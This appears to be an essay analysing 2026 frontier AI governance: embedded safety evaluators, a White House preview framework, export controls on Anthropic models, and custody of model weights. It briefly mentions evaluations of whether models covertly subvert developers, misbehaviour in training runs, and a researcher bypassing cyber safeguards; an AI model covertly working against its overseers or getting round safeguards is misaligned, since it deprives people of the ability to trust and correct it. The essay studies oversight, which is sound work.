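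| Developer and evaluator | Task | Access | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Assess risks, incidents and practices | Six people with company hardware, office space and roughly the access of Anthropic's risk teams; no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Anthropic cannot veto findings but can require narrow redactions |
| Anthropic and SecureBio | Review the biological and chemical weapons chapter of a risk report | More limited | Anthropic must approve publication |
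| OpenAI and Apollo | Assess whether models could covertly work against their developers | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and staff | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| OpenAI and METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed scope |
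| OpenAI and Transluce | Assess the quality and coverage of alignment tests | Selected models, tests, results and safety documents | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Analyse models' internals during training | "Deep access" to models and systems | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

OpenAI describes the access broadly. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying it includes checkpoints, source code, and training and evaluation data, "based on what each evaluation needs". The individual agreements are much narrower. METR's first assessment covers one training run, so a clean result would reveal little about the others. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) contrasts this with METR's October proposal, under which evaluators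 would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees. None could read the internal Slack messages where staff discuss their work. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

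Apollo's assignment is a serious attempt to check for hidden aims. Apollo will examine whether training rewarded subversion, whether strong tests provoke it, whether models attempted it during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. But Apollo's access falls short of an employee's. Zvi also notes that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, whereas Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists that check among the purposes of embedding evaluators.

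### Public testing institutes and the White House Accord

The American and British institutes also test models under voluntary agreements. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* describes their first joint pre-release test, which was of an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. The model completed 90 percent of the non-expert cyber tasks and 36 percent of the apprentice-level ones. Jailbreaks also got it to give answers that its safeguards should have prevented. CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test models before and after release.

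Public institutes know more about national security than most private evaluators, and their income does not come from developers. However, they still need developers to grant them access, and a company can leave a voluntary agreement. The 30-day government preview under Executive Order 14409 is a separate arrangement that is also voluntary.

In late September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that includes independent evaluation among its four safety measures. President Trump called it "morally binding". The Accord did not say how anyone should conduct the evaluations. On 3 December, officials met with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX and set dates, which CNA reported:

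- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce how it will introduce internal controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards in place for those controls.
- By the same January date, each "will aim" to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance.

The deadline for hiring an auditor falls a month before the deadline for the standards. If a company meets both deadlines at the last moment, its auditor will start work with no agreed minimum to check the company against. The companies could avoid this by publishing draft standards when they hire the auditor. The wording also doesn't specify how much the auditor may see, so a firm that reads only policy documents could satisfy it as well as one with access to checkpoints.

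### The European Union's power to demand access

The EU's AI Act gives regulators a right of access that does not depend on the developer's consent. Under Article 91, the European Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to hand over the documentation that the Act obliges it to keep, and any other information needed to assess compliance. If this information is insufficient, Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations and can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

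Both articles took effect on 2 August 2026, and it is unclear whether the AI Office has used either. Even an unused power can have some effect, because a developer that expects a demand may cooperate to avoid one. It can also make companies more guarded. RUSI reports that developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator, whereas an evaluator that cannot fine them might see more.

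It is also unsettled how deep a compulsory evaluation can go. Article 92 mentions source code but not weights, activations or training checkpoints, though "other technical means" could cover them. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, developers should give outside evaluators "appropriate access", but, as RUSI points out, the code does not define the term. Still, the EU's compulsory evaluations have a published legal basis that a developer can contest in court, whereas an evaluator whose voluntary access is too narrow can only complain or leave.

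Lawsuits are another way to compel disclosure. California sued OpenAI in November over what its attorney general called 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". Courts can order a defendant to produce documents, but they usually do so long after the events.

### Who pays the evaluator

METR says in *Featured Research* that it accepts no compensation for its evaluations, although companies have given it access and free use of their models. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it could withstand losing a developer's goodwill better than a small firm could, but it would still lose the access its work depends on.

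Anthropic will pay Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will test Anthropic's models and safeguards. Both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic also says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. A firm as large as Accenture would survive losing one client, but its evaluation team might not. Companies pay their financial auditors too, but accounting law and professional standards specify what those auditors must check, and AI evaluators have no equivalent yet.

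Goodfire's position at OpenAI is even less comfortable. Zvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. That may be useful for safety, but OpenAI should not present it as an independent check.

### Who decides what the public learns

The Indian Express reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' publications as late as 5 October. Anthropic disputes that this description fits all of its discussions, and its position appeared to soften within days. The company is now developing three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level need its approval to publish. Those at the upper two do not, but their publications are subject to redactions, which they may challenge in public without revealing the withheld text.

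OpenAI says it asks only for confidential information to be removed from reports and does not seek approval over the full text. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions. These terms are good, but they don't settle what counts as confidential. The amount of computing power behind a training run, for example, may be both a trade secret and evidence about risk.

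Apollo also accepted an unusual rule that it may publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week, Apollo might be able to confirm this from the monitor's records. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also gives the company a say over whether Apollo can publish facts that only its staff know. Apollo must also inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who is not on the approved list, which would discourage most people with bad news from talking.

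Evaluators may also hold back without any clause requiring it. METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's offices and edited their report's structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI's feedback. They say that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. But they acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents influenced how they drafted and redacted the report. A developer that can decline to invite anyone next time therefore has considerable influence over what evaluators publish.

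### Time and legal protection

That investigation was planned for two days but took six, spread over three visits. The researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. Three people had 18 working days between them, compared with about 500 for Apollo's six people over four months if they work full time. The Hugging Face team had so much material that it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, said the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. Evaluators therefore gain little from access to records unless they also have time to read them.

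Employees and outside researchers also need protection when they report a problem in good faith. Zvi writes that OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside safety collaboration. He expects the firings, justified or not, to make other employees more cautious about talking to evaluators.

Researchers without an agreement have less protection. They test models through ordinary accounts, and developers' terms commonly forbid attempts to get around safeguards. Someone who finds a jailbreak and reports it could lose the account or, in principle, face a lawsuit. A safe harbour is a developer's public promise not to suspend or sue researchers who follow set rules, such as reporting the flaw privately first and leaving other people's data alone. More than 200 researchers, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, have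 signed a letter calling for protection from retaliation, along with broad access and independent control of findings. Developers would give up little by offering a safe harbour, because they could still act against anyone who broke the rules.

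## Government control over who may use a model

A government can seek the power to examine a private company's model before release, to help choose its first users, or to forbid some people to use it. Since June 2026, American commentators have often called all of this "licensing", which hides how much these powers differ. Officials who only examine a model learn about its risks, but the company can still sell it. If they also help choose the first users, they affect which businesses get a head start. Forbidding use needs the force of law, because a company can refuse a request.

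| Power | Basis | Example from 2026 | What an unwilling developer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examining a model before release | Executive Order 14409, section 3 | OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6's capabilities for officials | Decline |
| Helping to choose the first users | The same section or, for GPT-5.6, an informal request | OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 | Decline, at least on paper |
| Forbidding use | Export control law | The June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Comply, obtain a licence or go to court |

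When officials choose who may use a model first, everyone else has to wait. If officials also decide when the wait ends, their choice of first users works as a ban on everyone else.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) on 2 June 2026, and the Federal Register published it three days later. Section 3, on the release of new models, gave agencies 60 days to set up a testing process and a framework for working with developers.

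Under clause (a), agencies develop classified tests of models' advanced cyber capabilities and set the threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the cybersecurity agency CISA. The tests cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that was dangerous in biology but mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

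The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order itself does not define a covered frontier model. There is a fair reason to keep the tests secret, since a developer that knew them could train a model to score just below the threshold. But a developer without good contacts in Washington cannot tell whether its next model will qualify without asking. Clause (b)(i) lets it ask while the model is still under development.

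Clause (b)(ii) provides for government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners". The period ends when those partners get the model, even if the public gets it later. For example, if a company plans to give a model to selected banks on 1 October, officials could have it from 1 September. The clause also calls for confidentiality, security and intellectual-property protections, and for limits on what the government may do with the model. Nothing in section 3 lets officials stop the release if they find a serious problem on the last day. They would have to persuade the developer or use another law.

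Clause (b)(iii) lets developers work with the government to choose the trusted partners. The stated aims are secure innovation and better cybersecurity for critical infrastructure. The order sets no criteria for partners, no limit on their number, and no way to settle disagreements between the developer and the government. Section 2 directs agencies to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models where appropriate, which gives some idea of who should benefit.

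Under clause (c), section 3 does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This gives developers limited protection because the clause restricts only section 3. Section 5 leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact, including the Commerce Department's power over exports. It also denies anyone a right to sue under the order, so a developer that hands over its model and hears nothing for a month has no claim based on the order.

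The Congressional Research Service says the scheme could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declines to take part, the threshold is too narrow, or 30 days is too short. It also warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems gives attackers another target.

### The unpublished framework and the GPT-5.6 preview

*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agencies met their 1 August deadline, but that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The framework was still unpublished in September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders could not tell which models the framework covered, who could read it, or whether it stopped developers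 from sharing models with foreign governments.

The reasons for classifying the tests do not apply to the whole framework. Nobody could use a list of deadlines or the rules for choosing partners to build a cyberweapon, so the government could publish the procedure and keep the threshold secret.

Officials had influenced the choice of a model's first users well before the framework existed. On 26 June, OpenAI announced a preview of GPT-5.6, limited at the government's request to a small group of trusted partners. Sam Altman called this bad news and said the company had planned an open launch. Sources differ on the government's role in choosing the partners. OpenAI said only that their participation "has been shared with the government". PYMNTS reported that the administration approved them, and Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) says the government vetted them. Sharing a list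 gives the government less control than submitting it for approval, but a company under that kind of pressure would be unlikely to give access to a partner officials had objected to.

On 8 July the administration gave OpenAI what Axios called a green light for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that this decision formalised government approval of public releases. "Formalised" seems too strong for a decision that covered one model and followed no published rules. But OpenAI did wait 12 days for permission that the executive order did not require.

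The administration's approach later appeared to soften. Law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the voluntary White House Accord of 29 September as a shift towards companies policing themselves. On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy and report within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI. The Accord's audits and internal controls do not determine who may use a model, and a voluntary accord cannot remove the statutory power that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June.

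### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

According to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials that a researcher at his company had bypassed some of Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Accounts of what happened next conflict. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the finding as narrow and says the government had presented its evidence only verbally.

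The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It was an "is informed" letter, which the department uses to tell a particular company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Such a letter takes effect at once, whereas an ordinary rule usually requires a public draft and a comment period. The department had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to Rozenshtein (2026) in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, this was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

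The ban on foreign nationals covered everyone except American citizens and lawful permanent residents. Anthropic shut off both models for all users within hours but left its other models running. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Reddie suggests that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. That could be true, but Anthropic put Fable's audience at hundreds of millions of people, and no company could have verified that many people's nationalities that Friday evening.

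Two weeks later, on 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. In his letter, quoted in Fortune (2026), he wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress". The exemption covered the organisations named in Annex A, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Reddie, citing the news site Semafor, describes the recipients as major American firms and government agencies, while Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, calls them a small group of American cybersecurity firms.

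Mythos therefore returned before Fable, although Fable has stricter safeguards. This order makes sense if officials trusted a short list of users more than they trusted Fable's filters.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable was available worldwide the next day. According to Sobhan, Anthropic had agreed to:

- detect and address security risks proactively
- cooperate with the government on protocols for Fable, Mythos and future models
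- report malicious activity to the government

Lutnick added that the department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments. The dispute was over one weakness in one model, but it ended with commitments about models that Anthropic had not yet built. Lutnick also wrote on X that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026), though none of the three commitments defines that alignment.

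### Is answering a prompt an export?

The order was lawful as written only if three premises are true:

1. Export law lets the Commerce Department control Fable 5 and Mythos 5.
2. Giving someone an answer from a model exports or releases the model.
3. The provisions that the department cited cover all foreign nationals.

The letter relied on the Export Administration Regulations, which govern what American companies may send abroad. Rozenshtein considers model weights the clearest fit for these regulations, because the weights are the technology itself. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that Anthropic could nonetheless use an exception for widely disseminated software.

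That exception creates a dilemma for the government. If answering prompts counts as releasing a model, Anthropic had already released Fable to a very large public, which helps the company's claim to the exception. If it doesn't, ordinary use was not an export. The department could reply that giving customers accounts is different from publishing software that anyone may pass on. The exception would not help with Mythos 5, since only selected partners had it.

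The second premise is harder to defend. Under the regulations' deemed export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. If Anthropic showed the weights to a French engineer on a work visa in San Francisco, the law could treat this as an export to France. But a French customer who asks Fable a question never sees the weights.

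The Harvard essay cites a 2016 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls. In it, BIS explained that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. For users abroad, the department would have to argue that Anthropic sent the model out of the country, although only the model's answers crossed the border.

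The department's best reply is probably that enough answers may amount to the model, through distillation, so supplying them could amount to a release. The Harvard essay responds by comparing this to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and software translates it into object code, which a computer runs. The deemed-export rule covers source code but not object code, even though an engineer can sometimes, with a lot of work, reconstruct the source code from the object code. If that possibility does not make sharing object code a release, the possibility of distillation should not make supplying an answer a release either. The comparison is good, and a Fable customer receives less than the holder of object code, who has a program that runs without the developer's help.

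Rozenshtein has another theory that avoids this problem. The regulations define technology to include information necessary for the development or use of controlled items, which include some equipment and software for cyberattacks. An answer that supplied such information could itself be controlled technology, and Anthropic releases its models' answers to users. This theory could justify controlling some answers, but it would not justify stopping a Canadian nurse from asking Fable to explain a tax form unless Anthropic's filters were so unreliable that only a complete ban would work, which the two sides disputed. The Harvard essay adds that the letter named the models, not any category of answers, and did not identify the controlled items that the answers might help to build.

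The third premise fits the cited regulation poorly. Section 744.22 concerns military-intelligence uses and users from specific countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but the letter covered all foreign nationals and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The department also cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. That provision is probably the better basis for such a broad order, but it does not settle whether using a model is an export.

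Sanctions law reaches services more readily than export law does, since the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud-based services. However, Congress has barred the use of those sanctions powers against "informational materials", which arguably include Fable's answers.

On these arguments, the order was most defensible for foreign employees who handled the weights, though section 744.22 seems to cover only some of them. It was much less defensible for customers. Legion LegalTech, an American start-up that had built its product on Fable, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. The company claimed that the directive exceeded the government's powers under the export statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion dropped the case once access returned, as its lawyers' firm, Spencer Fane, confirmed in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments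 on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The court therefore never ruled on any of the three premises, and the department could make the same claim in its next letter.

### The control on weights and the remote access bill

The January 2025 control on closed weights was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a set of Biden-era controls on advanced chips and models. The rule gave weights their own category, 4E091, on the export control list. The control's threshold was 10²⁶ training operations, which would take ten thousand chips about 116 days if each performed 10¹⁵ operations a second.

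The Trade Compliance Resource Hub (2025) explains that exporting such weights to any country required a licence, and that BIS would presume it should refuse every application. An exception allowed some weights to be exported without a licence. According to King & Spalding, a law firm, the rule extended to weights that companies produced abroad with chips based on American technology.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, which the administration said had "stifled American innovation". BIS did not formally repeal it until 19 November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Both Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay treat the rule as already gone in June 2026, when it was still in the regulations, although BIS had never enforced it.

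The Commerce Department could in theory have revived the export control category for model weights against Anthropic, but that would have meant enforcing a Biden rule the administration had publicly rejected. It also would have done little to stop foreign customers, who never receive the weights. Rozenshtein notes that a control on weights would mainly affect foreign employees, including some of the researchers Anthropic would need to fix a security problem. Holland & Knight confirm that the November repeal removed both the category and the related rule on weights produced abroad. "Is informed" letters do not depend on either.

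In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would address the gap for hosted services by extending export controls to foreign remote access to controlled American technology. Rozenshtein takes the bill as a sign that existing law does not clearly cover such access. The bill is reasonable evidence of this but not proof, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power they think an agency already has. The House vote alone did not change the law that applied in June.

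The November rule on chips for overseas data centres limits the computing power that Chinese companies can rent, but it does not restrict who may send prompts to Claude.

### The security case

The government may have information that a developer lacks, such as intelligence about which hospital or power company a foreign state plans to attack. The government also has less to lose from taking a model offline. Sacks accused Anthropic of having "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". Whether or not that was fair, a company that earns money from a model has a reason to consider the model's weaknesses minor.

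The need for speed also supports the order. An attacker can use a jailbreak on the day it is discovered, so a government that had to publish a draft rule and wait for comments would act too late. Sobhan reports that the administration was concerned about misuse by military and intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia, and that CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models' capabilities to nuclear weapons. The comparison is loose, but it shows how seriously officials took the risk. Officials also eased the restrictions in stages and lifted them completely after 18 days, which suggests that they meant to force a repair and not to close the business.

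Several critics accept that a government needs some power of this kind. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessment found to pose unacceptable risks. Anthropic objected to the process and the evidence.

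The evidence remains the least convincing part of the government's case, because the government has not published enough for anyone to judge how dangerous the weakness was. If other public models could do the same things, as Anthropic maintained, suspending Fable did little to reduce the risk. Rozenshtein wrote that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on comparable models.

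Nationality was also a poor way to decide who should lose access. The letter would have let an American criminal keep using Fable but cut off a Danish hospital. The rule makes more sense as protection against foreign spies, but a spy could use an account in an American's name. It stopped criminals and spies only because Anthropic shut everyone out.

### Secrecy, favouritism and allies

Without published rules, developers do not know what they must do to release a model, and the public cannot check whether officials treat companies alike. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the system "opaque, almost vibes-based". The Center for American Progress gives a hypothetical example in which an administration names the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic National Committee, a trusted partner before an election. It offers no evidence that anything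 like this has happened, but if it did, the people left out might never find out.

Trusted partners also get a commercial advantage. Members of the Annex A list had Mythos 5 five days before anyone else regained access even to Fable, and OpenAI's partners had GPT-5.6 for 12 days before the government approved a broad launch. A lead of days is small, but it would become more valuable if previews lasted months. Large companies are also more likely to have someone in Washington who can ask for a place among the trusted partners. Established developers have a similar advantage, since a new company has fewer ways to learn where a classified threshold lies. However, the executive order names rural hospitals and community banks among those that agencies should help. An official record of who received access, published after each launch, would show whether they got it.

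Some critics suspect that the export order was retaliation against Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk during a dispute over military use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. On 27 August a federal judge struck down the designation, ruling that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) quotes her as writing that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" to punish and retaliate. Her ruling concerned a different action by a different department, so it does not show that the export order was retaliation. The restrictions on GPT-5.6 are evidence against retaliation because OpenAI had no comparable quarrel with the administration, as Lee observed at the time in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026).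 However, OpenAI received a request rather than an order, so the two companies were not treated alike.

Allies' main concern is that the June letter did not distinguish them from America's adversaries, so a British bank lost access on the same terms as a Russian intelligence officer. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called the power to cut off access a "kill switch" and a reason for the European Union to secure its own AI. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* examines the same dependence on American models from an Indian perspective. Stratfor warns that restrictions on American models could help Chinese companies sell competing ones abroad.

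The security case conflicts with the concern about allies. The government wants to be able to cut off any foreign user quickly, but the more easily it can do so, the less sensible it is for a foreign hospital or bank to depend on an American model. An exemption for named allied countries would have prevented much of the harm on 12 June. It would also have let spies operating from those countries keep their access, though this seems a minor drawback given how easily they could use an American's account instead.

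### Does "voluntary" still fit?

The order's framework is voluntary in its text, and no penalty applies to a developer that stays out. However, the developer also has to consider what else the government might do. Suppose that cooperating costs D days of revenue through delay, that an export order would cost L days of revenue, and that refusing to cooperate raises the chance of such an order by q. Considering money alone, the developer should cooperate when

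D < q × L.

GPT-5.6 waited 12 days for a broad launch, and Fable was offline for about 19. If an order cost a developer only 19 days of revenue, cooperating would be the better choice only if refusing raised the probability of an order by more than 63 percentage points. But customers who lose a service overnight may not come back. If their departure cost another 100 days of revenue, an increase of about 10 points would be enough. The 100-day figure is hypothetical, but it shows why the government doesn't need to make explicit threats if developers remember what happened to Anthropic.

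Cooperating may not protect a developer much either. Anthropic worked with the US government, among others, to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, and it still received the letter. The executive order does not guarantee that a developer who completes the 30-day review will avoid later restrictions. This reduces q and weakens a developer's reason to join. The government could encourage companies to volunteer by committing not to restrict a reviewed model unless new evidence appears.

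*What Should Be Done* (2026), posted on 26 June by the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, argued that the order had in practice established an involuntary system of preapproval. The events of that month give the argument considerable support. But most of the evidence for compulsion comes from two cases, two weeks apart, before the framework was finished, and the September Accord suggests that the administration did not settle on approving every release. "Voluntary" accurately describes the framework's legal form, but it is misleading for a company deciding whether to refuse a specific White House request, as long as an export order can follow the same evening.

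An actual licensing law could be easier on developers than this arrangement, because it would normally set criteria and a deadline, require reasons for a refusal, and allow an appeal. Rozenshtein wants Congress to establish standards and a defined process. The Center for American Progress would give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. The center describes two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at some of this.

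A law could let an order take effect immediately but require the government to show its evidence to a judge within a few days, in private where necessary. This would address a possible objection from officials that a judge's review would be too slow for a cyberattack. Under such a law, the Commerce Department could still have acted on the evening of 12 June, but it would have had to defend the order long before the 18 days were over.

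## Custody: who holds the weights and what the holder owes

The Commerce Department could take Fable 5 offline with one letter because Anthropic held the weights and ran the model for all its users. Other models run on the machines of several organisations. Whether an owner or a government can stop such a model depends on who holds each copy and what that holder has agreed to do with it.

### Ownership, control and custody

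A custodian holds a usable copy of a model and has duties to others regarding it. Control is the practical power to decide whether the model runs, who may use it and which version they get. For example, if a bank runs a licensed model in its own data centre, the developer owns the model, the bank has custody and its staff have access. The bank and the developer share control, since the bank can switch the model off but only the developer can supply the next version.

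A party can have control without possession, as the Commerce Department did with Fable's weights. A thief who copies the weights has possession and a good deal of control, but not custody, because the thief has accepted no duties.

A custodian may owe any of six duties:

- protect the weights against theft, tampering and accidental release
- use them only as agreed
- log who runs, copies or changes them
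- refuse to transfer them without permission
- return or destroy them when the arrangement ends
- preserve them, so that a working copy exists when someone needs it

Failing to protect the weights usually does the most damage, because nobody can recall a stolen copy. Thiergart (2025) says in *Security* that some developers still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops. A single custodian may therefore hold many copies, and its logs have to cover all of them.

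Destruction is the hardest duty to verify, because a holder can show that it wiped a particular disk but not that it kept no other copy. The duty to destroy can also conflict with the duty to preserve. If a hosting contract ends during an accident investigation, investigators may need the exact weights that the host has promised to delete. The parties should therefore agree in advance which duty takes priority.

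### Who holds the copies now

A developer that does not share its weights owes most of these duties only if a law, a contract or a public promise creates them.

When a cloud company hosts another firm's closed model, as Amazon does with Claude, the developer depends on the host's security as well as its own. A large host has strong commercial reasons to protect the weights, because other developers would leave after a leak. But hosting contracts are mostly confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether a host must log its own engineers' access, or how soon it must delete the weights when hosting ends.

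A developer gives up more control when it places weights inside a customer's network. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in August that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was running on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network. Researchers from three American nuclear weapons laboratories share the machine to study subjects such as plutonium ageing. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* describes the plan as a deployment by OpenAI, working with Microsoft. The custodian could therefore be OpenAI, Microsoft, the Department of Energy or Triad National Security, the contractor that manages Los Alamos. Neither announcement sets out who may copy the weights, whether OpenAI sees any logs, or what happens to the copy when o3 is obsolete.

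Apple and Google have disclosed similarly little about custody. They announced in January 2026 that Apple's next foundation models would build on Google's Gemini, and that Apple's AI features would keep running on its devices and its Private Cloud Compute servers. Their announcement did not cover who owns the resulting weights or what Apple must delete if the partnership ends.

Microsoft has stronger rights to OpenAI's models than an ordinary host would have. Under an agreement announced in October 2025, it may use OpenAI's models and products, including the weights, until 2032. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods end in 2030 or when an expert panel confirms that OpenAI has built artificial general intelligence, whichever comes first. The companies later made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive but kept the 2032 date. In their announcements, they do not explain how Microsoft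 must store the weights or whether it must destroy them in 2032.

Claude Gov, Anthropic's model for national security users, is the best-documented customer-site arrangement because a lawsuit made many of its terms public.

| Arrangement | Who holds a usable copy | Known limits on use | Who can see the use | What happens at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer alone | The developer | Its own policies and the law | The developer | The developer decides |
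| Claude on Amazon's cloud | Amazon | Anthropic's usage policy | Depends on the contract | Not public |
| OpenAI's o3 on Venado | Not public; the weights run on a laboratory computer | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Claude Gov on military systems | The department or a contractor | Two prohibited uses, by contract | The customer, not Anthropic | The department ordered removal within 180 days; proof of deletion not public |
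| Gemini-based models on Apple's servers | Apple | Not public | Nobody, by Apple's account of its design | Not public |
| OpenAI's models at Microsoft | Microsoft | A licence until 2032 | Not public | Not public |

### Anthropic and the Department of War

The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has used Claude Gov since March 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the usual Claude safeguards that remained. Claude's training still applied because it is in the weights. A monitoring system gave each prompt a risk score, but it could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores. The usage policy permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.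 Judge Rita Lin called the policy "a purely contractual limit" because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it.

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two prohibitions. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree, or he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company.

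The department's first argument is that an elected government should not need a supplier's permission to decide how to fight within the law. According to Under Secretary Emil Michael, Anthropic suggested in December that officials could call the company in real time to request an exception to a prohibition. If so, that would be a poor arrangement for combat. But the argument is a reason to choose another supplier, and Anthropic repeatedly offered to help the department switch. The argument does not show that Anthropic is a security threat, and the department had granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance while the prohibitions were in force.

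The department also feared that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, change or shut down a deployed model or see the department's prompts. To change the model's behaviour, it must train a replacement, which cloud providers and the department test before anyone uses it. When Lin struck down the designation as retaliation in August, she also held that the statute behind it, Section 3252, concerns covert sabotage rather than open disagreement over contract terms. She found the designation hard to reconcile with an email Michael sent Anthropic a day later, which described the two sides as "very close" on contract language.

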